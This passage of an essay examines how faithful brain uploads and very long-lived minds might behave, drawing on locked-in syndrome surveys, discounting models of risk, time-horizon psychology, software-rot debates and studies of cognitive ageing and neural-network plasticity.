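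Even if the upload learns perfectly, we only know how Alice behaves in the situations she has been in. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, has suggested that human values may fail in situations unlike those that formed them. Machine-learning systems often work well on data similar to their training data and go wrong on anything else. Evolution and upbringing shaped our values in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, so the same could happen to us. For example, a man may have been fair all his life among people who could answer back, but his upload might not be fair if it had a thousand obedient copies of itself and power over millions of slower minds. The upload would still be a perfect copy, because the man would have done the same in that position, but neither he nor anyone else had ever had the chance to find that out.

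This is the positivity problem again. The upload shares every mechanism with the human it was copied from, but there are no human cases like the new one. How serious this is depends on the situation. *3. Uploading* predicts that faithful copies will have all the desires and drives of a human, and will therefore get upset if people treat them as slaves. The claim about desires and drives is too strong for the millionth minute, but the prediction about slavery seems quite safe, because humans have been slaves and we know how they felt about it.

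### A brain without its body

Some of an upload's circumstances would be new from the start, most obviously its lack of a body. Philosophers of embodied cognition such as Massimiliano Cappuccio object to uploading because they think a mind depends on a living body as well as a brain. One reply is that engineers can model the body too. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and other signals from the body among the inputs an emulation would need. If hunger and tiredness affect how people behave, an upload meant to behave like a person should get hungry and tired.

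This is a good reply if the body affects the mind by sending signals to the brain. It will not satisfy someone who thinks the living body is part of the mind. That person denies that the upload has a mind like ours, but may still agree about how it would behave.

The fly models provide some evidence on how much a body matters. Minnick and colleagues recorded the commands the network sent to the legs, then replayed them from a slightly rotated starting position with the senses disconnected. The fly reached 2 per cent of the odour sources, compared with 94 per cent when it could sense its surroundings, so the commands rarely worked without feedback from the body. But when Muñoz Arias replaced the muscles with motors and other devices, the leg reflex survived in 39 of 40 variations, although walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second depending on the device. These results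 suggest that a strange body might make an upload clumsy without changing what it tries to do, though a leg reflex is much simpler than a personality.

Hormones could matter more. An overactive thyroid can make a calm person anxious and irritable, so a small error in a model of the body might have a large effect on character. In 1994, Hanson expected that most of the early, not quite good enough models would go mad or attempt suicide because of errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion.

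The nearest human evidence about life with a body that hardly works comes from people with *locked-in syndrome*. Damage to the brainstem leaves them almost completely paralysed, usually able only to blink and move their eyes up and down, but they are conscious and can think normally. Bruno and colleagues surveyed 65 of them in 2011. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarizes the answers: 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. Only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Seven per cent wished for euthanasia, and 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

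Most people would not have guessed the first of these figures. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that studies have found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives tend to assume. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* concludes more generally that intuition may be a poor guide to what life is like after such an injury. The same caution applies to anyone who feels certain that life as an upload would be unbearable.

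The good results also seem to last. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) questioned 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. Their level of disability in 2007 was unrelated to how they rated their quality of life in 2013.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. People who had died, refused treatment or lost the ability to communicate could not answer, and those who were most miserable may not have wanted to. A six-year follow-up leaves out everyone who died sooner. The samples are also very small, because the condition is rare. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) found ten people in a national register covering eight years, and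 four of them took part in the interviews and questionnaires. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 people in Poland who were locked in because of the nerve disease ALS. It is also hard to interpret the answers of a group in which most people say they are happy and most would not want to be resuscitated.

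The comparison with uploads is also imperfect because people with locked-in syndrome still have bodies. They have lost control of them, but they still see and hear, their hormones still work, and they can still be in pain. The *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49 per cent of 51 patients reported pain that affected their sleep, thinking or quality of life. An upload might not have such pain, but it might also lack bodily feelings that every locked-in patient still has. The surveys cannot show how the absence of those feelings would affect a person.

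### Isolation and speed

Hanson guessed in 1994 that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, though he did not explain how it could make the attempt. He thought an upload with even very crude fingers and eyes or ears might find life worth living and do useful work, such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

The surveys of locked-in patients support the second guess, since blinking is a very crude way of acting on the world. They cannot test the first guess, because everyone who answered had some way of communicating.

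Experiments on sensory deprivation come closer. In the 1950s psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing frosted goggles and padded cuffs. Few lasted more than a few days, and many began to see things that were not there. Their situation was still much milder than an isolated upload's, because they could feel the bed and their own breathing, and they could leave. Prisoners in solitary confinement, who cannot leave, harm themselves more often than other prisoners do. But prisons often isolate people who were already disturbed, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the isolation. Hanson's first guess seems likely to be right, though the evidence comes from much less extreme cases than the one he had in mind.

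An owner who wanted to spare an emulation total isolation could easily do so. Kent accepts that an emulated life in isolation might be miserable, but he assumes that the programmers would supply a simulated world that seems full of interesting people.

A fast upload could be lonely even with a perfect connection. If it runs at a thousand times human speed, a friend who takes five seconds to answer a question keeps it waiting for 83 subjective minutes, and a friend who leaves for an hour is gone for nearly six weeks. People once kept up friendships by letter at this sort of pace, but they usually had someone else to talk to between letters. A fast upload would need company at its own speed. Hanson expects whole communities of uploads to settle on a common speed, mainly for economic reasons, which would also provide that company.

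Hanson also considered fast uploads with physical bodies. On his assumptions, a body that could keep up with a mind running about 260 times faster than ours would be 7 millimetres tall. Gravity would seem weak to it, and an artificial sun might rise 260 times a day. He suggested that many such uploads would want tiny trees and houses to make the place feel familiar, while others would reject the familiar and explore. No experiment on humans bears directly on this, but people already differ in how much they like novelty, and an upload would start with its original's taste for it.

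### Knowing that one is a copy

An upload would also know that it is a copy. Oesterheld predicts that uploads will be less likely than humans to resent having come into existence, because a new copy typically remembers deciding to make a copy, while no human is asked before being born. He admits that resentment is still possible, and mentions Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which opens with a newly made copy who resents existing.

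No human has been in this position. The closest parallel may be living with one's own earlier decisions, which people often resent. Someone who gladly agreed in March to give a speech in September can be angry about it by August. The copy might feel more resentment, because the person who made the decision may be enjoying life elsewhere while the copy does the work. Oesterheld's prediction probably holds for people who thought hard about which of the two they might wake up as.

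An upload could also worry about theft. Hanson points out that someone who steals a single copy could make millions more from it and torture them into working. He therefore expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security and to favour bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. This prediction is better supported than predictions about how copying would change a person's sense of self, because it assumes only that people would extend an ordinary fear to a new danger.

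### "Just as human as you or me"

Caplan's complaint that Hanson treats uploads as "just as human as you or me" was partly about consciousness and partly about psychology. In his summary at Econlib, Caplan predicted that people would choose unusually robot-like humans to copy, so that uploads would differ only modestly from other artificial intelligences. He thought it silly to discuss their love lives and religion. His prediction is about who gets copied, and it is compatible with the fidelity argument because a faithful copy of a robot-like person would also be robot-like.

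Hanson defended his wording by saying that he was applying the human and social sciences to uploads throughout, and that repeatedly calling them machines that act like humans would make the book unreadable. Caplan replied, also at Econlib, that he was not asking for awkward language. He repeated his complaint that the book leaves out biological humans, who by Hanson's own account become fabulously rich almost overnight.

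Caplan and Hanson both predicted how uploads would behave by reasoning from human beings, and both assumed that an upload would respond to a threat much as a person would. Caplan argued that owners would use pain and the threat of death to make uploads work, since terror is effective on workers who cannot quit. He cited Stalin's top scientists, who built nuclear weapons quickly while working in fear for their lives. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine and physical labour, and that the best comparison for uploads is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates by torture. They disagreed about whether uploads would be free to quit. A perfect scan of a brain would not settle that, because it depends on who owns the hardware and what the law says.

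## How a longer future would change motives

A faithful upload would start with its original's dispositions, but it might expect to live far longer. So might a person who had stopped ageing. Many people expect that a longer future would by itself make such minds extremely careful, because they would have much more to lose.

Stolyarov (2013), in *Life Extension and Risk Aversion*, makes this case with figures for car accidents. About 11 in 100,000 Americans died in one each year. At that rate, someone who lived for 10,000 years would have only a 33 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal crash. Stolyarov, who favours life extension, thinks that people with millennia ahead of them will find it barbarous that we took such risks just to get to the office.

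The arithmetic is correct, but it adds up the risk from 10,000 years of driving, and nobody has to decide about all those drives at once. Tomorrow's drive is equally dangerous for someone with forty years left and someone with 10,000. The two differ in how much they would lose in a crash, and that loss need not be proportional to the number of years.

### What a longer life is worth

Suppose that a woman values every year of life equally, and call that value 1. Each year she has a probability *h* of dying, so on average she can expect to live another 1/*h* years. She may also care less about years that are further away. Her *discount rate*, *r*, is the rate at which a year loses value for her with each year she has to wait for it. A year of life that lies *t* years ahead is then worth about e^(−(*h* + *r*)*t*) to her today, because she may not live to see it and because it is a long way off.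 Adding up all the years gives the value of her remaining life:

V = 1/(h + r)

The table shows this value, in years of present life, for several lifespans and discount rates.

| Average years left | No discounting | Discounting at 1% | Discounting at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 29 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 32 |
| No death at all | Unlimited | 100 | 33 |

If someone does not discount the future, a thousand-year life is worth 25 times as much to her as a forty-year one. If she discounts it at 3 per cent a year, the longer life is worth less than twice as much, and living forever would add hardly anything more.

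Multiplying the value of her life by Stolyarov's yearly risk of 0.00011 gives her expected loss from a year of driving. With forty years left, she loses the equivalent of 0.7 days of life if she discounts at 3 per cent, and 1.6 days if she does not discount. With a thousand years left, she loses 1.3 days with discounting and 40 days without. A person might well give up driving if it meant losing 40 days a year, but would probably carry on, as most of us do, if it meant losing 1.3.

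Whether people who live for a thousand years would avoid almost every risk therefore depends heavily on their discount rate, which nobody knows. *Discounting of delayed rewards across the life span* (1999) describes a study in which people discounted delayed rewards less the older they were. Concluding from this trend that a 500-year-old would hardly discount at all would mean extrapolating far beyond the data. A long future also cannot explain the trend, because the oldest participants were the most patient despite having the fewest years left. Growing up and gaining experience are more likely explanations. Even then, patience about rewards may be a poor guide to how much someone values a year of life in the distant future.

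The model's prediction about patience itself is firmer. Even someone with no preference for the present has a reason to take a reward now if she might die before a later one arrives. Suppose she will receive something worth 100 in fifty years, provided she is alive. If she discounts at 3 per cent, the promise is worth about 6 to her today when she expects to live another forty years, and 21 when she expects to live another thousand. If she does not discount, it is worth 29 and 95 respectively. The longer life expectancy multiplies the value by 3.3 in both cases, because the discount rate cancels out. Long-lived people should therefore be more willing to wait, whatever their discount rate.

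Stolyarov expects people with longer lives to worry about ice ages, meteor strikes and even the death of solar systems, but they would spend much money on preventing such distant disasters only if they discounted the future very little. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a disaster 500 years away counts for about a three-millionth of the same disaster today.

People may also not behave as the model implies. Young men have more years to lose than their fathers, yet they drive more dangerously. Immaturity could explain this, and a longer lifespan might not prolong it, but the example shows that other influences can easily outweigh the number of years at stake. The model assumes that every year is equally good, so the totals would be lower if life became dull after a few centuries.

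Stolyarov offers history as evidence that the effect is real. Life expectancy in the West has risen from about thirty in 1800 to about eighty, while violence, road deaths and smoking have declined. But as he acknowledges, these declines also helped people live longer, and people became richer over the same period. Much of the increase in life expectancy at birth came from fewer deaths in childhood, so the time horizon of a typical adult grew by much less than fifty years.

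### Losses one can recover from

Stolyarov makes an exception for financial and social risks. Someone with centuries ahead could go bankrupt, spend a few decades earning the money back, and try again.

The model supports this, but the result again depends on the discount rate. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job to start a business that has a one in five chance of success. Success would make every later year 10 per cent better, and failure would lose her the equivalent of two good years. If her remaining life is worth 40 good years, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so she should keep her job. If it is worth 1,000, the expected gain is 20 and she should start the business. But if she discounts at 3 per cent, even a thousand-year life is worth only 32 good years, so the expected gain is about 0.6 and she should keep her job.

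A long future makes it worse to lose everything, but it also gives people more time to enjoy a success and to recover from a failure. A patient person with a very long life could therefore be timid about mountaineering but willing to take bold risks in business. People who predict that immortals would be "risk-averse" often overlook this.

### Minds with backups

An upload with backups has less to lose from an accident. If it is backed up every five subjective minutes, as in Hanson's book, a 1 per cent risk of destruction means an expected loss of at most three seconds of experience, plus 1 per cent of the price of new hardware. An upload that thought this way might take risks that no human would consider, however long the upload expected to live.

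But restarting might fail. If *q* is the probability that it does and *s* is the time since the last save, an upload whose hardware is destroyed loses about *qV* + *s*. If its remaining life, *V*, is worth 1,000 years, even a one in a thousand chance of failure is as bad as losing a year, which is roughly 100,000 times as bad as losing five minutes. Such an upload should care far more about the safety of the archive than about how recent the last save is, so it might fear an unpaid storage bill much more than jumping off a roof.

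This assumes that the upload sees the restarted version as itself. An upload that sees the restarted version as someone else has as much to lose from an accident as a human with the same time horizon.

### What people want when they have more time

Psychologists have some direct evidence on how expecting more life changes people's goals. Most of it comes from research on *socioemotional selectivity theory*, which Laura Carstensen developed. According to *Taking time seriously* (1999), people's social goals mainly concern gaining knowledge or managing their emotions. People give priority to knowledge when time seems open-ended, so they are more eager to meet strangers who might teach them something, but they prefer to be with people they already love when time seems short.

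*Age, Time Horizons, and Preferences for Helping Colleagues* (2022) explains this difference. Emotionally satisfying activities are rewarding while one does them, but the benefits of exploration come later. For example, someone who makes a useful contact in the last week of her life will probably never use it.

Older people prefer familiar company more than young people do, but this might be because of their age rather than how much time they expect to have left. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz tested this in a study published in 1999. They asked older people to imagine that their doctor had just called about a medical advance that would let them live far longer than they expected. When the older people then chose whom to spend time with, their choices resembled those of younger people. In a related experiment, younger people who imagined that they would soon move to a new place chose close friends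 and family, as older people do.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Bring the Family Address*, a report on a lecture by Carstensen, describes a similar result with advertisements. Older and younger people usually preferred different ones, but the age differences disappeared when participants imagined a medical advance that would give them twenty more years.

These experiments are the most relevant to very long lives because they lengthened people's time horizons without changing anything else about them. An older person who imagines the phone call has the same body and memories as before. The experiments' weakness is that the call was imaginary, so participants did not have to live with their choices and may have reported what they thought someone with more time ought to want.

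Later studies have mostly examined what happens when time seems short. *Time perspective and social preference older and younger adults* reports two experiments, one with 101 younger adults and one with 42 younger and 39 older adults. People who thought of their time as limited more strongly preferred close companions to knowledgeable ones, but only when they were not mentally tired from exercising self-control. Tired younger adults preferred close companions regardless of how much time they had in mind. The effect seems real but not very robust, since everyday tiredness could hide it.

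The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test outside the laboratory. *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* reports that at the pandemic's peak, younger Americans preferred emotionally close companions as much as middle-aged and older people did. Once vaccines were available, younger people went back to preferring new acquaintances. This threat was real, which answers the objection about imaginary phone calls. But strangers were also a source of infection, so young people may have avoided them to stay healthy rather than because life seemed short.

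Together, these studies suggest that people who expect more life become more interested in novelty and less focused on the people they already know. An ageless eighty-year-old might socialize like a student. This is compatible with the prediction that she would take fewer risks with her life, because meeting strangers rarely endangers it.

### People who expect fewer years

Economists have studied people who learn that their lives will be short. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited disorder that gradually destroys parts of the brain, with symptoms usually beginning in middle age. If one parent has the mutation, each child has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. Because this is a matter of luck, the children who inherit it should otherwise be much like those who do not.

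*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had started with the same risk of Huntington's disease. Those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and less job training. Economists would expect this if people treat education as an investment, since a shorter life leaves less time to benefit from it. A 10 per cent shorter life expectancy went with a rate of college attendance about 10 per cent lower.

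Unlike the people in Carstensen's experiments, these people made real, expensive decisions. But the disease can affect thinking and mood before the obvious symptoms appear, which might make studying harder, and it takes away healthy working years as well as years of life. So some of the difference in education may have nothing to do with expectations.

Oster and colleagues treat health as an investment too. A man who expects Huntington's disease to kill him at 55 gains little by quitting a habit that would have killed him at 70. By the same reasoning, someone who expects to live for centuries would gain a lot by quitting, unless medicine has also made the habit harmless.

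### Whether to learn a new method

The investment argument also applies to people in the middle of a career. Suppose a scientist has built her reputation on one method when a better one comes along. Learning it would take three years, during which she would produce nothing, but afterwards she would produce 20 per cent more per year. If she will retire in ten years, she gives up three years' output and gains only 1.4 (0.2 × 7), so she should stick to the old method, even though she would advise any student to learn the new one. If she has 200 years left, she gains about 39 years' output (0.2 × 197) and should start at once.

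In this example, retraining is worthwhile for anyone with more than 18 years left. Discounting at 3 per cent raises the threshold only to about 24 years, so the discount rate matters much less here than it did for the conclusion about fatal risks. Most thirty-year-olds already have that much time, so a longer career would mainly change the behaviour of people who would otherwise be close to retirement.

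This gives some hope that a society of very old people would not be stuck with old ideas. An eminent scientist near the end of her career may be able to defend an outdated theory until she retires. If she had another century to work, she would probably lose the argument eventually, but she would also have time to learn the new theory and do well with it.

But a longer future also gives people more reason to hold on to power. If the scientist decides whom her institute hires, she might use her position to protect the old method for 200 years instead of ten. She could also keep putting off the retraining, since there would always be time later. And the calculation assumes that she could still learn the new method in only three years after centuries of doing things differently, which may not be true.

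In a reply to a reader, Stolyarov argues that long-lived people would also have more reason to behave well, because they would be more likely to experience the consequences of their actions. For example, a scientist who invented data would have to worry about exposure for centuries. The reader had imagined a dictator who grows increasingly paranoid and surrounds himself with more and more henchmen. Both could be right, because a long future gives people a stronger reason to protect whatever they expect to benefit from later, whether that is a good reputation or a secret police force.

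### Long-lived animals

In biology, the related *pace-of-life* hypothesis holds that some animals grow slowly, mature late, live long and avoid danger, while others grow fast, take risks and die young. The reasoning resembles that of the value-of-life model, since an animal that could breed for many more seasons loses more potential offspring by dying today. Biologists first proposed the hypothesis to explain differences between species or populations and later extended it to individuals within a population.

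*Paceless life?* (Royauté, Berdal and colleagues, 2018) combined 179 estimates from 42 studies of how animals' behaviour correlates with their physiology, growth, lifespan and similar traits. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect support for the hypothesis. The average was 0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.14), so the true average may well be zero. Support was stronger in invertebrates (0.23) than in vertebrates (0.02), and in females the correlation was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts (−0.16). Estimates involving lifespan itself averaged 0.14, also not clearly different from zero. The analysis excluded articles that only compared species, so tortoises may still be more cautious than mice for the reason the hypothesis gives.

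The hypothesis also implies that risky behaviour shortens life. Smith and Blumstein (2008), in *Fitness consequences of personality*, found that bolder animals reproduced more but survived less well. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020), in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, revisited the question, mostly by reanalysing other researchers' original data. Unlike the earlier analysis, theirs separated each animal's typical behaviour from its variation between occasions. Across 24 species, they found no clear relationship between riskier behaviour and survival (a correlation of 0.07, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.20). In the wild, riskier animals lived longer (a correlation of 0.16).

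Moiron and colleagues suggest that bold animals in the wild may get more food, and that being in better condition helps them avoid predators. They also suggest that biologists may have measured the wrong behaviours. Biologists counted an animal as taking risks if it was active, aggressive, bold or quick to explore, and some of these behaviours may not be very dangerous.

More recent work suggests that the pattern varies with the surroundings. Darmis and Guenther (2026), in *Evidence for Environment‐Specific Pace‐of‐Life Syndromes*, followed 344 female house mice throughout their lives in enclosures with either high- or standard-quality food. They describe overall support for the hypothesis as mixed, but report evidence that the syndromes depend on the environment. *Ecological conditions drive pace-of-life syndromes* compares two populations of mosquitofish under identical laboratory conditions.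 The slower-living fish were bolder on average, the opposite of what the hypothesis implies.

Even if long-lived animals had turned out to be more cautious, that would not have shown that expecting a long life makes anyone careful. If mice are cautious, it is because cautious ancestors left more descendants, not because mice calculate how many seasons they have left. A drug that stops ageing would change a woman's expectations, but not the caution she inherited from ancestors who rarely lived past eighty. Comparisons between animals are more relevant to an alien species that has been long-lived for a million years.

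### How many years the evidence covers

The human studies all concern changes of a few decades. In Carstensen's experiments with advertisements, imagining twenty extra years was enough to remove the difference between old and young people. A twenty-year-old already expects to live for about sixty more years. Nobody has tested whether expecting a thousand would make her more interested in strangers than she is now. If her interest depends on whether the end seems near, the extra centuries might not change it.

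The Huntington's result cannot continue indefinitely either. If half of young people go to college and attendance rises in proportion to life expectancy, then everyone goes once life expectancy has doubled, and living even longer cannot raise the proportion any further. (People might take a second degree, or a tenth, but Oster and colleagues' estimate is not about that.)

How much this gap in the evidence matters for fatal risks again depends on discounting. When the horizon grows from forty years to a thousand, the value of life increases, and at a discount rate of 3 per cent almost half of that increase comes from the first sixty extra years. Researchers could observe that part if medicine improved enough for people to expect to live another century. Without discounting, 94 per cent of the increase comes from later years, for which nobody has any data.

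People who expect twenty or thirty more healthy years will therefore probably study and retrain more, and take more interest in new people. We can reasonably expect the same of someone with a thousand years ahead, but we have no good reason to think these tendencies would keep growing with each extra century. A mind without backups would plausibly also be more cautious about death. But this prediction rests mostly on a simple model, and depending on the discount rate, the extra caution could range from barely noticeable to the mind's most obvious trait.

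## How centuries of experience would change a mind

A mind that lives for a thousand years will, if nothing goes wrong, accumulate a thousand years of experience. An upload's hardware might be as good as new by then, because its owner can replace it, but the upload would have lived through far more than anyone has so far. In 1994, Hanson worried that so much experience might drive very old uploads mad or stop them from learning.

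Hanson wrote that the madness would come about in some way nobody yet understands, and compared the problem to software reaching its capacity limits. His later argument is more definite. He expects minds to become rigid as they adapt to their surroundings, for the same reason that old software does.

### Old minds and old software

Hanson defends this view in *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, where he reports the same tendency in product designs, species and individual cells. Suppose a bank's software engineers decide early on that every customer has exactly one address, then write a thousand features that rely on this. Allowing a second address would have taken an afternoon in the first year, but by the twentieth it takes months. After enough decisions of this kind, writing a new program takes less work than changing the old one.

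Hanson distinguishes between a system's *content*, which is easy to add to or change without changing the rest of the system, and its *architecture*, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. If minds work like this, an upload could keep learning facts long after it had lost the ability to learn new ways of thinking. A 400-year-old lawyer might easily memorize this year's statutes but be useless under a legal system built on different principles.

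The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* He points out that the Linux kernel started as a way to run Unix on one kind of PC. By 2015, when he wrote, over 14,000 programmers had contributed to its 20 million lines of code, and it ran much of the internet and was the basis for Android phones. He thinks constant modification made it far more flexible, and credits much of this to *modularity*, which means dividing a program into parts that do separate jobs. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines that control the sound chip, and an engineer can replace those without touching the rest. Lemire thinks brains are modular too. He once taught himself a way to check whether a number is divisible by 7, later learned a better one, and can now barely remember the first.

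Lemire also says that if Hanson were right, we should be able to measure a program's age by the damage from past changes, and heavily developed programs should age faster than those that programmers rarely touch. He believes the opposite happens.

Hanson replied that programs like Linux last because the problem they solve is stable enough for their core architecture to stay the same. When a new problem needs a different architecture, people usually have to start again. Lemire had attributed much of this starting over to young programmers' preference for writing new code over reading old code, but Hanson thinks it happens far too often for that to explain it.

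Lemire's examples show that heavy modification need not make a system rigid. But they are famous survivors, and a fair test would include the programs that companies abandoned. Hanson's reply has a different weakness, because no example could count against it if we call a part "content" whenever it turns out to be easy to change and "architecture" whenever it does not. To predict anything about an upload, he would have to say beforehand which parts of a mind are architecture, including whether a native language or a sense of humour counts.

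The comparison with software also has an important limit. Linux stayed flexible because thousands of people who could read its code reorganized it. Nobody can read a brain this way, and a mind that simply lives and learns has no programmers to reorganize it.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias usefully distinguished an architecture that loses flexibility as people adapt it to particular content from one that was never flexible enough for a world that has since changed. The two look alike from outside, but if an old upload cannot cope with a new world because human brains were never suited to it, a thirty-year-old upload will not cope either. We could attribute the old upload's failure to experience only if the younger one coped better.

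### Slower answers from a fuller memory

Old people are slower than young people on many tests and find some new things harder to learn. They have more experience, but their brains have also aged physically, which an upload on good hardware would avoid. To predict how experience would change an upload, we need to know how much of the difference between old and young people comes from having learned a lot.

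Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014), in *The myth of cognitive decline*, argued that greater knowledge accounts for the pattern of older people's scores on many common tests. Older people know more, so they have more to search through when they try to remember something. The researchers tested the idea on computer models of learning, which have no cells to wear out. *An Aging Brain Is Still Pretty Smart* (Brink, 2014) describes how they gave the models representing older people much more information than those representing younger people. Live Science's *The Myth of Age-Related Cognitive Decline* reports that extra teaching alone made a model slower at recognizing words, as older people are. The models also reproduced the greater variation among older people's scores.

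A follow-up study looked at memory for pairs of words. In the standard test, people hear pairs such as "jury–eagle" and must later supply the second word when they hear the first. Average scores fall from 78 per cent among people in their twenties to 70 per cent among people in their thirties, which is surprisingly early for a brain to be failing. Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, in *The mismeasurement of mind*, simulated the test with a well-known rule for how animals and people learn associations. Each time the learner hears a word, the rule changes the strength *V* of that word's link to a possible second word:

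ΔV = a(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the second word follows and 0 if it does not, ΣV is how strongly all the cues present predict the second word, and *a* is the speed of learning. If the cues predict "eagle" and it does not come, the link weakens and can fall below zero. The model's training included "jury–eagle" ten times, but it included "jury" with "duty" or "summons", and "eagle" with "baby", far more often. "Jury" eventually came to predict the absence of "eagle". Although the model's ability to learn had not declined, it would have to unlearn this association before it could learn the pair.

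If experience with a language causes the difficulty, people with less of it should do better than others of the same age. Ramscar, Sun and colleagues gave a German test to 20 native German speakers aged roughly 38 to 53 and to 20 native Mandarin speakers of about the same age who had learned German later. The Mandarin speakers did better on most of the pairs, even though they knew much less German. Among the older participants, those with doctorates, who have probably read more than most, did worse than those without.

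These results are hard to explain if the test only measures how well a brain is working. But the groups were small, and the "older" participants averaged about 44. The Mandarin speakers also did worse than the native speakers on the hardest pairs, where experience should do the most harm if the theory is right. Ramscar and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin speakers tried to link these words through Chinese, in which they also had a lifetime of experience. That may be true, but the researchers had not predicted it.

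Other critics accepted the point about words but doubted that it applied more widely. MindBlog's *The myth of cognitive decline with aging?* (2014) objects that this point does not explain the decline in attention and processing speed. A reader of Language Log's *Too much information* made a similar objection, citing tests that use hardly any words, such as imagining a shape from another angle or reacting quickly to a signal. Scores on these tests also fall with age, and a large vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause.

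Brain scans also provide direct evidence of deterioration. The psychologist Denise Park told Brink that they show shrinkage in areas concerned with learning, reasoning and memory, even in healthy old people. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* summarizes Timothy Salthouse's account, in which a general slowing of the brain is the main cause of mental decline with age. Someone who takes longer to work out what a speaker has said, for example, has less time to think about what it implies.

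Both causes could be at work, as Park thought. According to a text from the University of Tübingen, Ramscar's group accepts that decline may happen even in healthy ageing, but holds that scores on tests like the word-pair one are not evidence of it. The decline we see in old people therefore probably exaggerates what experience alone would do to an upload, though nobody knows by how much.

### How much a 500-year-old would remember

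Even the part that comes from experience might not keep growing for centuries. Neurocritic's *Hot Topic* (2014) quotes the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, who compared the 2014 model unfavourably with Homer Simpson's theory that every new thing he learns pushes something old out of his brain. Rabbitt complained that the model made no allowance for forgetting, which could stop the store of memories from growing, or even shrink it.

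Forgetting would limit what a person accumulates much more at 500 than at 80. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she learns 1,000 new things a year and forgets 2 per cent of what she knows each year. Her total will approach 50,000, where she forgets as many things as she learns. She knows about 32,000 things at age 50 and 50,000 at 500, so after living ten times as long she has only about 1.6 times as much to search through. An upload that forgets as its original did may therefore never have 500 years' worth of memories. One that kept perfect records would, but its memory would then work differently from a human one.

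The time it takes to find a memory also depends on how the mind searches. If it checked every item in turn, a store ten times as large would take ten times as long to search. Lemire doubts that people search this way, and points out that Google would be unusable if it did. If each step rules out half of what remains, as in looking up a name in a telephone book, searching 100,000 items takes about 17 steps and searching a million takes about 20. A 500-year-old with a well-organized memory might therefore take only slightly longer than the rest of us to remember something.

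Difficulty in unlearning is closer to what Hanson had in mind. *Prediction in the Aging Brain* reports that older adults have trouble letting go of recently learned associations that no longer apply, and that slower thinking explains only part of this. The paper does not show whether the rest comes from brain ageing or from their earlier learning.

### Scientists who stay in the field

Scientists provide another sort of evidence, since their work requires them to change their minds. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new theories are accepted only when their opponents die. Readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed about whether biological ageing could explain this stubbornness.

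*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. As their careers went on, scientists became more likely to combine ideas that nobody had combined before, but less likely to publish disruptive work. The researchers counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the older work it relied on. James Evans, one of the researchers, says that older scientists are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight them.

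Some of the figures suggest a milder effect. The average age of the works a scientist cited rose by about one month for every year of her career, whereas it would have risen by twelve months a year if she had stopped reading altogether. If the trend continued for 500 years, the average age of the works she cited would be about 42 years higher than when she began.

*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) criticizes both the study's measure of disruption and its use of the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 as a natural experiment. The average age of cited works has been rising for a century in any case, and it rose in very similar ways in Britain and the United States. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, but by this measure none of them has more disruptive science than the United States.

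Even if the trend is real, experience may not be the cause. Senior scientists have less time to read because they run laboratories and review other people's work, and Evans adds that admirers push well-known scholars back towards the work that made them famous. Steimer reports that the researchers also found that moving to a new university and meeting unexpected collaborators affected what scientists cited. An upload that became a junior researcher again every fifty years would escape some of these pressures, however much it remembered.

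### Artificial networks that stop learning

Artificial neural networks allow a cleaner test because their parts do not wear out, so if one becomes worse at learning, its training must be responsible. Readers of Overcoming Bias also argued about whether such networks rot. One was confident that they do not, because they can use what they learned on one task to learn the next. Another was very sceptical, and thought that networks had yet to face the kind of complex system in which the problem arises.

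Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard networks do lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This is different from forgetting old things. The researchers used pictures from 1,000 categories to give networks a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a very simple network with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse.

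The same thing happened to a simulated robot ant that was learning to walk. When the researchers changed how slippery the floor was every 2 million steps, a standard learning method did worse after each change. Even when the floor stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. By then most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to anything.

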